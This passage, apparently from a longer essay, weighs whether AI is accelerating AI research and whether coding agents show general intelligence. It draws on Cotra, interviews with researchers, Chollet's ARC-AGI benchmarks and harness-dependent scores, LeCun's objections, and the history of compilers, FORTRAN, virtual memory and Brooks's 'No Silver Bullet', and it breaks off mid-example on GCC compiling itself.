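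In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that AI has already begun to speed up AI research. Cotra works at METR, but she didn't work on its investigation of Anthropic or see the unredacted report. She reasons that AI must be speeding up researchers much more than overall progress, because their labour is only one input to progress. She estimates, with great uncertainty, that doubling the overall pace would require researchers to work about ten times faster. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. This is the most direct evidence so far for the fourth premise, though METR redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. The step to superintelligence also assumes that rising scores on a capabilities index amount to progress toward everything superintelligence requires.

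### What AI researchers think

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

Seventeen of the 25 participants described roughly the same path, in which AI systems become very good at coding, then work more independently, and eventually make their own discoveries. One company researcher said that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D". Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves, but 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth.

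Participants at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path through incremental improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. Exceptions included a professor who saw nothing to stop AI from doing a PhD student's work, mostly through an enormous automated search over design choices.

Fifteen participants, optimists and sceptics alike, distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI systems can already produce ideas in large quantities. A PhD student said this might be so hard because most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, but models tend to learn what is typical of their data. The student added that even experts with decades of experience struggle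 to identify the most valuable ideas.

The interviewers also asked what evidence would change people's minds. The answers included:

- an AI system that writes 10,000 lines of code without an error
- one that completes tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours
- one that trains a medium-sized language model almost entirely on its own
- a tenfold increase in the productivity of AI researchers
- a new method of training models that an AI system proposes and shows to work at large scale
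- better judgement of research ideas, including in fields the system wasn't trained on
- more even ability across different kinds of work, such as mathematics and creative writing

Someone could now argue that AI has reached the tenfold productivity milestone at Anthropic. Cotra says staff there informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to her own estimate, although people can easily misjudge how much a tool helps them. The last two milestones would be better evidence for the argument from ability, because they concern what coding agents might still lack. A system could reach most of the others by being an excellent engineer.

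The reasons participants gave in the study are more useful than the counts of how many gave them. Ten participants came through professional contacts or recommendations, and seven were chosen because they had published relevant work, including criticism and defence of the intelligence explosion. The other 157 people invited might have answered differently. The interviews also predate the agents that changed Karpathy's practice in early 2026.

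Participants had several explanations for the split between companies and universities. Researchers at the companies said they had watched first-hand as the technology improved and earlier objections failed. Others pointed out that believers are more likely to take jobs at the companies, and that companies that depend on investors have an incentive to exaggerate. Academics have incentives too. One participant said that anyone who raised these ideas at a university risked looking like "a bit of a crackpot".

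Companies have a substantial commercial interest in this view. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the systems whose abilities are in question, and Clark notes that a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence had just raised $500 million to automate AI research. According to Cotra, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Such a claim can attract both investors and regulators. Clark's reliance on public benchmarks helps because outsiders can check many of them, but they can't easily check how much faster a company's researchers work. This is one reason Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to consider mandatory reporting.

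### Whether AI is a tool or labour

Patel's objection to Karpathy, that an AI able to replace a person would be "labor itself", is the most direct reply to the comparison with compilers. He thinks a shortage of talented people holds back much of the economy, and that billions of additional minds could relieve it by inventing products and starting companies. He expects these AI systems to find jobs or found businesses without anyone planning where to put them, as smart, experienced immigrants do.

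Karpathy answered that "computing was labor" too, and that self-driving cars are now taking over driving in the same way. He also accused Patel of assuming a sudden jump to a fully general human in a box, whereas Karpathy expected systems that could do some things and fail at others.

Karpathy is right that machines have replaced workers before, so replacing labour doesn't by itself set AI apart. But those machines replaced people at particular tasks. When computers took over arithmetic, the people who had done it could move to work that computers couldn't do, including new work that computers created. Patel has in mind a machine that could do the new work too. The history of computers would be a poor guide to the effects of such a machine, because in that history people always had other work to move to.

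A machine like that wouldn't require a sudden jump in ability either. Suppose AI systems do 90% of the work in a research project instantly, and people do the remaining 10% at their usual pace. The project can then go at most ten times faster. At 99%, it can go a hundred times faster. At 100%, human effort no longer limits the project, though computing power and the length of experiments still do. Steady progress in AI could therefore have its largest effects when AI takes over the last few percent of the work. Patel made a similar point about jobs, suggesting that the last 1% a person still does becomes extremely valuable until a machine takes over that too.

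So Patel makes the stronger argument about what AGI would do, but he doesn't show that today's systems are close to it. He told Karpathy that he was "not talking about LLM coding bots". "Labour itself" is another way of describing generality and independence, and the argument from ability depends on showing both. The argument from acceleration requires less, because an AI that could replace only AI researchers might still greatly speed up AI research.

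### Many specialised tools

Eric Drexler thinks automating AI research doesn't require a general system. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, he describes people combining many specialised tools, each of which makes research somewhat easier, into increasingly automated workflows. The tools are often AI systems, so the research they speed up also improves them. He rejects the traditional picture of a single machine that rewrites itself until it becomes superintelligent.

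One of Drexler's examples is automatic differentiation. Training a neural network requires calculating how a small change to each of its internal settings would affect its errors. Researchers once worked out the formulas by hand for each family of models, which was slow and easy to get wrong. Software such as Theano then automated the mathematics, and Drexler credits this, along with large datasets and graphics processors, with setting off the deep learning revolution. Theano followed explicit rules, so the work it automated was routine in the economists' strict sense. The software greatly accelerated AI research without having any general ability.

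Drexler adds that coordinating the tools is itself a task, so "nothing hinges on the generality of any tool". If he is right, the argument from acceleration can succeed even if the argument from ability fails. Companies could automate every part of AI research with narrow systems, none of which would resemble a general mind.

He leaves open the possibility of general intelligence and suggests that generality can belong to the whole collection. If the collection could produce a new specialised tool whenever someone needed one, he thinks it would be natural to call it artificial, general and intelligent. This fits definitions of AGI based on what a system can do. A definition based on what a single model can learn would be harder to satisfy, because the collection might have to build and train a new tool for every unfamiliar task.

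The weak point is coordination, because someone or something has to decide which tool to use, notice when its results make no sense and recognise when a new tool is needed. People who do this remain a bottleneck, while a language model would need a fairly broad understanding of the work to do it, which puts some of the generality back in a single system. Drexler partly concedes this when he says that language models now provide "a more integrated kind of generality" and can understand tasks, judge results and use other tools.

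Developments since then have favoured the more integrated kind. The coding agents in Clark's essay write code, run experiments and supervise other agents, often with the same underlying model in each role. Drexler also cites neural architecture search as a specialised tool that can produce genuine novelty, but Karpathy dismissed that method after trying his coding agent. These examples suggest that the most useful research tools have been getting more general, at least within software, and that the argument from ability can't be dismissed just because narrow tools could in principle have done the same work. They don't refute Drexler, since even Karpathy's agent worked on one narrow project.

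## The view that performing tasks does not show general intelligence

One can accept that coding agents are more general than earlier research tools and still doubt that their work shows general intelligence. François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize organisation, made the best-known argument for doubt in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that developers can make a system skilled at a task by giving it enough training data or by building in knowledge of the task. A high score is therefore weak evidence of intelligence unless one also knows how much training data and built-in knowledge the system had.

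### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet calls skill "merely the output of the process of intelligence". He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking four things into account:

- *Scope*: the range of tasks considered. For general AI, he thinks the right comparison is with human intelligence.
- *Priors*: what the system has before it starts learning, such as rules that engineers wrote into it.
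- *Experience*: the data or practice it learns from.
- *Generalisation difficulty*: how much the situations it has to handle differ from those it practised on.

Leaving out some weights, one can write the definition as:

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Chollet measures these quantities with algorithmic information theory, which is based on the length of the shortest program that can produce something. Nobody can calculate those lengths exactly, so in practice the definition is mainly a guide to designing tests.

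Suppose two programs start with the same basic knowledge, and each can repair 80 out of 100 faults in a company's software. One practised on a million repairs and the other on a thousand. They are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the one that needed only a thousand is far more intelligent. If the company switched to a programming language that neither program had seen, one might need another thousand examples and the other another million, and nobody could have predicted this from their scores on the 100 faults.

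Real systems can need a lot of practice. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, began by learning from 971,000 recorded human games, or about 18 years of non-stop play at ten minutes a game. AlphaStar then practised against copies of itself.

Coding is one of the easiest skills for an AI system to gain through large amounts of training. AI companies have vast amounts of public code to train on, and they can generate almost unlimited practice because a computer can check whether a program passes its tests. This weakens the argument from ability but not the argument from acceleration, since a repaired program runs equally well however many examples the system needed to learn to repair it.

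Chollet's definition also makes generality a matter of degree. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) points out that a system that learns more efficiently can apply its intelligence to a broader range of skills, so being more intelligent is the same as being more generally intelligent.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, agrees that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. The choice of definition matters because a system that had practised every existing profession a million times might meet the one in OpenAI's charter, since it could do most economically valuable work, but Chollet would consider it unintelligent. Such a system would struggle when a new profession appeared.

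### What chess showed

Chess is the main historical precedent for this argument. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who were developing one of the first chess programs, wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would "seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". This was reasonable to expect, because people who play chess well plan ahead, judge unfamiliar positions, study books and learn from their defeats.

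Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining around 200 million positions a second and scoring them with rules that its engineers had refined with help from grandmasters. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet concludes that a person can use general abilities to learn chess, but that playing chess does not show that a machine has such abilities, because it can play by a shortcut that doesn't give it any.

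The chess precedent doesn't show that coding has a similar shortcut. Chess has 64 squares and fixed rules, whereas a program can be about almost anything. The models that write code also answer legal questions and translate poems, which Deep Blue could not do, though how well these models perform outside coding is a separate matter. But in 1958 the shortcut in chess wasn't obvious to three of the people best placed to see it. People judge what a task requires by watching other people do it, and chess is good evidence that such judgments can be badly wrong about machines.

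### Fair revisions and moved goalposts

A standing complaint about arguments of this kind is that people call a task a mark of intelligence until a machine does it, and then say that it only took calculation. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is often credited with the summary that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. If critics really decide this way, no achievement could change their minds.

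The complaint came up again in September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived", and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* criticises Huang for never defining AGI. It also criticises Marcus, who had helped develop the definition based on ten human abilities, for turning instead to ten requirements he had named in a bet. Forrester thinks several of these look more like requirements for superintelligence.

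A revision is fair if it identifies something about how the machine succeeded that shows the task can be done without the ability people cared about. Often one can check this with a related task. Deep Blue couldn't learn draughts, as it could have if it had been good at planning in general. By contrast, "it's only calculation" is true of every computer program, so a critic could say it about any result. It also helps if critics state their reservations before the result is known and say what would change their minds.

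The complaint against Marcus is only partly fair by this standard. If his requirements include things that almost no human can do, they are a poor test of human-level intelligence. But he offered them as the terms of a bet, which he would lose if AI met them.

### ARC-AGI as a test of learning

Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, with his 2019 paper to measure the efficient learning he had in mind and so make his argument testable. Each shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one that Willison shows, the solver must draw a line between single blue squares and turn any rectangle it crosses blue. The rules vary from puzzle to puzzle and require very little knowledge, so memorising old answers shouldn't help much.

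Language models did very poorly on these puzzles for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which had trained on the public puzzles, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" and said that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models never could.

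Scores fell on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles released in March 2025. eWeek reported scores between 0% and 1.3% for three models from DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in that year's competition reached 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. By September 2026, GPT-6 had reached 95%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

Chollet was less impressed by the progress on ARC-AGI-2 than he had been by o3. In remarks to Fast Company, reposted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, he described the companies' methods as "preemptive brute forcing", meaning that they tried to guess every possible puzzle in advance. This applies his 2019 objection to his own test, since the companies gained skill through practice. The contributor who reposted the remarks predicted that language models would score highly on ARC-AGI-3,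 the next version, that believers would say AGI was seconds away, and that Chollet would accuse the companies of gaming the test and release ARC-AGI-4.

ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with small games. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), human designers made each game by hand, and players get no instructions, rules or stated goals. They have to try actions, see what happens and work out what counts as winning.

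The scoring comes closer to Chollet's definition than a count of correct answers would. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that each level's score is the number of actions a human needed, divided by the number the AI needed, and then squared. If a person takes 10 actions and an AI takes 100, the AI gets 1% for that level. It gets no bonus for using fewer actions than the person. Only actions in the game count, not thinking, so the score measures how much experience of the game the AI needed. Humans solved all 135 games, and the best AI model at launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%.

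Scores rose much faster than on the earlier versions. GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%.

A high score on one version of ARC-AGI doesn't guarantee a high score on the next. In November 2026, ARC Prize listed Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. This supports Chollet's suspicion that a system can do well on a test of general learning without having that ability.

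### Why one model has two scores

Astra's two scores come from two different *harnesses*, the software around a model that passes it information and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. The model must decide what to write in its notes, which it carries through the game. The 99.9% comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarise older parts of a long session.

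OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had shown how much this matters. The official harness at the time discarded GPT-5.6's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from only a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the old material raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

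ARC Prize responded that standard settings keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Many news reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made the same comparison, and gives the like-for-like figures as 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

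The higher score is arguably the fairer comparison with people, who can remember what they were thinking a moment ago. OpenAI's memory features also contain no hints about the games, and any developer can use them. A hand-built harness can contain such hints. In a test with Duke University that The Decoder describes, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness made for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Whoever built the harness presumably supplied much of the intelligence behind the 97.1%.

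Some harnesses fall in between. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. They report about 99% on the public games using models older than Astra. ARC Prize has not verified this score, and the researchers reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better result. Even so, their work suggests that the models could already do much of what the games required once someone had told them how to approach them.

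ARC Prize now publishes both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness shows how models compare under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features built for it. The gap matters less than it did in September, since Astra's successor GPT-6.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 all had listed scores above 97% by late November. But ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from either harness, so these scores may not come from the Standard harness.

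### What the scores mean for Chollet's argument

Astra's result is evidence against the view that AI can only do what it has practised. With the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. That baseline was the median among players who completed the level, which is easier to beat than the one The Decoder described at launch, the second-best of ten first-time players. Still, ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines, and it now says that the best models match people once they understand a game.

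ARC-AGI-3, however, counts only the actions taken in the game, whereas Chollet's formula divides by all of a system's experience. A company could train a model on thousands of invented games so that it learns games of that kind quickly, and the score would not count that training. Commenters in a Hacker News thread with intenex quote a February 2026 post in which Chollet expected ARC-AGI-3 to be saturated in "about one year", and warned that scores would rise fast if large companies targeted it. Because he expected high scores without expecting AGI, such scores are weaker evidence of AGI. It is unclear how far OpenAI targeted the games. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) complains that outsiders know little about how the system works, and says the key question is how robust its abilities are. He expects plenty of problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

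Soon after the launch, Chollet also said that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. ARC Prize has kept to this position. In its analysis of Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, it calls the model "meaningful progress towards generalization" but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It acknowledges that the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, and that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. Mike Knoop, another co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

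This looks like a fair revision. ARC Prize said at launch that saturating the test wouldn't prove AGI, and it admitted that its prediction about efficiency was wrong. The forum contributor was right that another benchmark would follow, since ARC Prize is considering how to test recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation. It would be reasonable to lose patience if new benchmarks kept coming forever, but ARC Prize describes the purpose of the series as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. If its designers can no longer find anything that people learn easily and AI doesn't, the series will have nothing left to measure.

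### The missing ideas

Another objection, this one to the argument from acceleration, is that automating AI engineering may not bring AGI much closer if AGI needs ideas that nobody has had yet. An AI able to find those ideas might have to be built using them, so it may be impossible to automate the search until people have found them.

Continual learning, which Karpathy also considered missing, is one of the abilities people often say AI systems lack. Another is data efficiency, the ability to learn from a few examples, which is close to what Chollet means by intelligence. A third is *hierarchical planning*, which means pursuing a goal through smaller goals at several levels. For example, someone moving house has to book a van, pack the kitchen and wrap each glass. If the van company cancels, they change the date without reconsidering how to wrap a glass.

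Chollet has made this kind of argument himself, writing in the abstract of a 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". ARC Prize started its competition partly to encourage new ideas, on the grounds that "no one knows how to build AGI".

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, makes the strongest version of the claim. He thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence, however large they become, and he left Meta to found AMI Labs, a company built around an alternative. He argues that text leaves out most of what people and animals know about the physical world, and that predicting the next word is a poor basis for predicting the consequences of an action. He often points out that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. His alternative is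 a *world model*, which would learn largely from video how situations change, while ignoring details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. A system could use it to predict the results of different actions, at several levels of detail, before choosing one. If he is right, agents that speed up work on language models are mostly speeding up work on systems that will not reach human-level intelligence.

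ARC Prize found that Astra invented its own shorthand for the objects and rules in each game it played and used it to plan ahead. Marcus, who has argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, called this "extraordinarily vindicating". A product built on a language model can therefore construct something like a world model, at least of a grid where the same action always has the same effect. Video of a busy street would be a much harder test. The games also provide very little evidence about continual learning. Astra can carry what it learns from one level to the next, but the model itself does not change, however many games it plays.

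Some people reply that many of the missing ideas may already exist. Computer science and neuroscience journals contain decades of proposals that nobody has tried with modern hardware, and agents could test them in bulk. Suppose one proposal in 5,000 leads to an important advance. A laboratory that tests 200 a year would wait 25 years for a success on average, while agents that tested 20,000 a year would find about four a year. The agents would need enough computing power, however, and some ideas show their value only in very large and expensive experiments. Karpathy's agent worked so quickly partly because it was training such a small model.

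AI systems may also start having the ideas themselves. Jack Clark doubted in May 2026 that they could yet invent anything radically new, but NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that he has since changed his forecast and now thinks AI able to build its own successor is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. He bases this partly on recent mathematical results that look creative and partly on TasteVal, a test of research judgement that compared AI systems with 24 human experts on eight tasks from real AI development. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the human baseline at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt.

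This seriously challenges the idea that agents lack research judgement. But TasteVal covers designing experiments and interpreting results, not choosing which problem to work on. LeCun disagrees with the rest of the field about that choice, and a system could get full marks on TasteVal while working on the wrong problem.

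## What compilers and operating systems automated, and whether AI resembles them

Earlier automation of programming also left people to choose which problem to work on, though machines have taken over much of the rest of the work since 1950. The engineers who built the first compilers and operating systems recorded what they thought they were automating and how much effort it saved, so we can check how closely AI resembles these tools.

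### Hopper's compiling routine

In the early 1950s, a mathematician who wanted a computer to evaluate a formula had to translate it into the machine's instruction code. Many programs needed the same routines, such as one for calculating sines. To reuse a routine, the programmer had to copy it without mistakes and change its memory addresses to fit the new program.

Grace Hopper, a mathematician who worked on UNIVAC, the first large electronic computer sold commercially, proposed giving this work to the computer. Her paper *The Education of a Computer* (1952) uses the example of y = e^(−x²) sin cx. A mathematician using the system would break the formula into five steps: square x, raise e to minus that power, multiply x by c, take the sine, and multiply the two results. For each step, they would look up a routine in a catalogue and write down its short code and inputs. A program called a compiling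 routine would then find each routine in a library, change its addresses, and add instructions to pass results from one step to the next. She wrote that with a well-stocked library, programming took hours instead of weeks.

The compiling routine followed explicit rules throughout, so its work was routine in the economists' sense. Hopper described it more grandly, writing that the aim was to replace the human brain with a computer "as far as possible" and that "the compiling routine is the programmer". She also described a second kind of routine that worked out the formulas for a function's derivatives. She wrote that UNIVAC now had a mathematical education equivalent to a second-year college student's, and that she hoped it would soon be a candidate for a graduate degree.

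She was presumably half joking, but her remark is a simple example of the argument from ability. A student who can differentiate complicated formulas has usually learned much other mathematics along the way, whereas UNIVAC had only the rules that programmers gave it.

Others were more modest. *Use of Automatic Programming* (Bauer, 1956) gave a definition in which the computer takes over "certain clerical tasks" that the programmer would otherwise do by hand. According to a later introduction to Benington's *Production of Large Computer Programs* (1956), the common goal at a programming symposium that year was to produce instructions for less than $1 a line.

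### FORTRAN

John Backus and his team at IBM started work on FORTRAN, short for "formula translating", in 1954. It let scientists write formulas almost as they would on paper, and a translator program turned them into instructions for the IBM 704 computer.

Most programmers doubted that this could work well. Backus (1981), in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, recalled that they saw programming as a creative art that required human inventiveness. Earlier automatic systems had made computers run five or ten times slower, which convinced programmers that a machine couldn't write efficient programs. They were also tired of publicity that credited these systems with "almost human abilities" to understand what users needed, when the systems did clerical tasks, and did them awkwardly. Backus and his team believed FORTRAN might fail if its programs ran only half as fast as handwritten ones.

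They therefore put most of their effort into efficiency. Given a formula, the translator assigned each operation a level, so that carrying out the operations in order of level would give the right answer. It then removed unnecessary work. If B/2 appeared twice, for example, the finished program would calculate it only once. Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957) reported in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* that the translator often arranged arithmetic in an order no one would have expected from the formula, and that many of its instructions didn't correspond to any particular line the scientist had written. The translator did all this by following explicit rules, although programmers had thought such work needed inventiveness.

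Backus and colleagues illustrated the effort saved with the case of a programmer who took a one-day course and then wrote a program in four hours, using 47 FORTRAN statements. The computer translated them into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The first results were wrong, but the programmer found the mistake by looking at them and fixed it. He estimated that writing the program by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown amount of time for debugging. The team admitted that a single case, chosen by the people who built the system, was weak evidence. Overall, they thought FORTRAN made coding about 4 to 20 times faster, with the largest gains in programs with complicated loops.

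Better evidence came a year later from the Service Bureau Corporation, a company that wrote programs for clients and kept careful records of its costs. Backus (1958) reports in *Automatic Programming* that each working instruction cost the company about a quarter as much with FORTRAN. But writing and debugging programs usually made up only half to three quarters of the cost of solving a problem. Cutting that part to a quarter would reduce the total cost of a $100 job to between $44 and $63, or about half.

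In 1958, about a year after its release, FORTRAN was producing more than half of the machine instructions for the 66 IBM 704s equipped to use it. Google reports that AI also generates about half of its code. The two figures measure different things, because Google is counting code in languages that people still write by hand, while compilers have long produced nearly all machine instructions. But FORTRAN shows that a program can produce most of the code at dozens of organisations without any general ability.

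Backus made early versions of both arguments about AI. He defined machine thinking as information processing that leads to behaviour we would call thinking in a person. By that standard, he wrote, devising an efficient program for a complex task could count as thinking. He also expected automatic programming to help researchers study thinking, because their experimental programs would need to be very long. John McCarthy at MIT was already using FORTRAN to write a chess program, and two IBM researchers were using it to write a geometry theorem prover, which they expected to reach about 16,000 machine instructions. Some of the people writing such programs felt that writing them by hand would have been virtually impossible.

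### Batch monitors and virtual memory

Operating systems automated the work of running a computer. On many early machines, an operator loaded one job, waited for it to finish, and loaded the next, so the expensive computer sat idle between jobs. From the mid-1950s, programs called batch monitors took over the step between jobs. The operator loaded a stack of jobs on cards or tape, and the monitor started each one when the previous one ended. Operators still had to change the tapes and deal with anything the monitor had no rule for.

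Memory was a harder problem. A computer could work only on information in its main memory, which was fast but small, so the rest had to be kept in slower storage. Programmers divided long programs into segments and planned when each segment should replace, or "overlay", another. Denning, in *Virtual Memory* (1970), explains that this planning was fairly easy while programmers knew both the machine and their own program in detail. It became harder as languages like FORTRAN, which automated another part of their work, shielded them from the details of the machine and their programs grew more complex.

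Some engineers thought programmers should keep managing memory themselves because they understood their own programs best, while others wanted to automate the work. Backus had described a program called SLAM that divided a FORTRAN program into groups of routines and brought each group into memory when it was needed. In 1961 engineers at Manchester, in England, proposed a more general method, now known as *virtual memory*, for their Atlas computer. It lets people write programs as if main memory were much larger than it is.

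When a program refers to an item, the computer looks up where it is. If the item is in main memory, the program carries on. Otherwise, the computer pauses the program and fetches the item, removing something else if main memory is full. It chooses what to remove by a fixed rule, such as removing whatever has gone unused for longest. Fetching an item can take more than 10,000 times as long as using one already in main memory, so a poor rule can make the program much slower.

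David Sayre, who had worked on the FORTRAN translator, compared automatic and manual "folding" in *Is automatic “folding” of programs efficient enough to displace manual?* (1969). Folding meant fitting a program into a memory too small for it. Sayre discussed measurements of an automatic unit built at IBM and concluded that it performed satisfactorily under the conditions tested when used with some care. He also argued that manual folding caused or worsened several of computing's other problems, and he expected automatic folding to become a normal part of most systems.

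Sayre asked whether the mechanism performed well enough to replace people, which it could do without working the way they did. A programmer planned overlays by understanding what the program was for and what it would do next. The automatic system used only a record of which parts the program had used recently.

This can fail badly when the rule doesn't suit the situation. Suppose a program cycles through five blocks of information in order, main memory holds four, and the system always removes the block that has gone unused for longest. To make room for block 5, it removes block 1, which the program needs next. To bring back block 1, it removes block 2, and so on, so every block is missing when its turn comes. A person watching would soon see the pattern and leave three of the blocks in memory. Denning describes a similar failure, called "thrashing", in which performance collapses because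 several programs together need more memory than there is.

### What Parnas and Brooks thought was left

By the 1980s, people had been expecting automatic programming for almost 40 years. *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) quotes a 1985 remark by the software engineer David Parnas that automatic programming had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than programmers had at the time. The history supports Parnas, since each new tool seemed like automation until it became the usual way to write programs. In 1954, as Backus recalled, many people used the phrase for systems that let them write short names in place of numerical codes. A few years later, it meant FORTRAN.

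Parnas also thought that in most cases people had to specify the method for solving a problem, not just the problem. The first example in the 1957 FORTRAN paper, for instance, calculates a root of a quadratic equation, but the scientist had to supply the formula for the root because FORTRAN could not derive it from the equation.

Frederick Brooks, who had managed development of a large IBM operating system, divided the difficulties of building software into two kinds. *Accidental* difficulties come from the tools people use, such as an awkward programming language or a long wait for results. *Essential* difficulties come from the software itself and would remain in any language. They include designing the parts of a program, working out how those parts affect one another, and testing whether the design is right.

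He thought that the biggest past gains had come from removing accidental difficulties. Most observers credited high-level languages with making programmers at least five times as productive. Time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once, shortened the waits that had made programmers forget what they were doing. Such gains eventually run out. Once a computer responds in about a tenth of a second, for instance, people can't notice any further improvement.

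Brooks argued that removing accidental difficulties can make programmers ten times faster only if these difficulties take up at least nine tenths of their time. He doubted that nine tenths of the work was still accidental and predicted that no single development in the following decade would improve productivity tenfold.

Brooks thought the hardest part of building a software system was "deciding precisely what to build". Clients usually don't know exactly what they want, and can't know until they have tried a few versions. He didn't expect AI to help much with this. Some programs could already go directly from a problem to a solution, but they were for jobs like sorting, where a few numbers describe the problem, many methods are known, and there are explicit rules for choosing among them. Ordinary software has none of these properties, and Brooks found it "hard even to imagine" how the approach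 could be extended to it.

### Which difficulties coding agents remove

Coding agents clearly remove accidental difficulties. They save programmers from having to remember the exact form of a command or learn a new language, as when Karpathy had a model rewrite part of his project in Rust.

AI coding agents also deal with some essential difficulties. Suppose a dentist asks an agent for a web page where patients can book appointments. The agent has to choose how to store the bookings and what to do when two patients want the same slot. Someone would have to make these choices in any programming language. Brooks also counted as essential the arbitrary rules that other people set and software has to follow. A payroll program, for example, has to fit tax laws and banks' file formats. FORTRAN's translator had no information about such rules, but a language model may have learned a lot about them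 in training.

The dentist also has to decide how late patients can cancel, which she may not have thought about. The agent can ask her or guess, but the choice is hers. The agent can still help indirectly with this hardest part. Brooks recommended building prototypes so that clients could find out what they wanted, and if an agent can build one in ten minutes, the dentist can try several in an afternoon.

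"Deciding what to build" therefore involves choosing a result and finding a design that achieves it. Compilers only work out the details of the machine code. Agents already do much of the design, as one did in Karpathy's training experiment.

Brooks's arithmetic gives a rough check on this. If staff at Anthropic really work about 12 times faster, as Cotra says they informally report, AI has cut the time their work takes by about 92%. Either accidental difficulties made up more of the work than Brooks thought possible, or AI is removing essential ones too. I think the second is more likely, because programming tools developed since 1986 had already removed many accidental difficulties. But people who get faster tools often change what they work on, which makes before-and-after comparisons unreliable.

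Whether Parnas's remark applies to agents depends on the request. If someone asks for a list sorted by date using a particular method, they are programming in English, and the agent is acting much like a compiler. But a person who writes "find out why payments are failing" has described a problem without a method, and may not know one. Agents can often handle both kinds of request, which is roughly the extension Brooks found hard to imagine.

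### A compiler that compiles itself

Compilers can improve themselves in a limited sense. According to Backus, Corrado Böhm was the first to describe a compiler in its own language, in 1954. GCC, a widely used free compiler, is written in a language it can compile, so when engineers write a new version, they can use it to compile itself.

Suppose developers add a rule to GCC that makes compiled programs run faster, and they already have the old version of GCC on their computer. GCC's manual describes a build in three stages. The times below are invented.

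1. The old compiler translates the source code of the new version. The resulting compiler applies the new rule to everything it compiles, but the old compiler didn't apply the rule to it. It therefore runs at the old speed and takes ten minutes to compile GCC.
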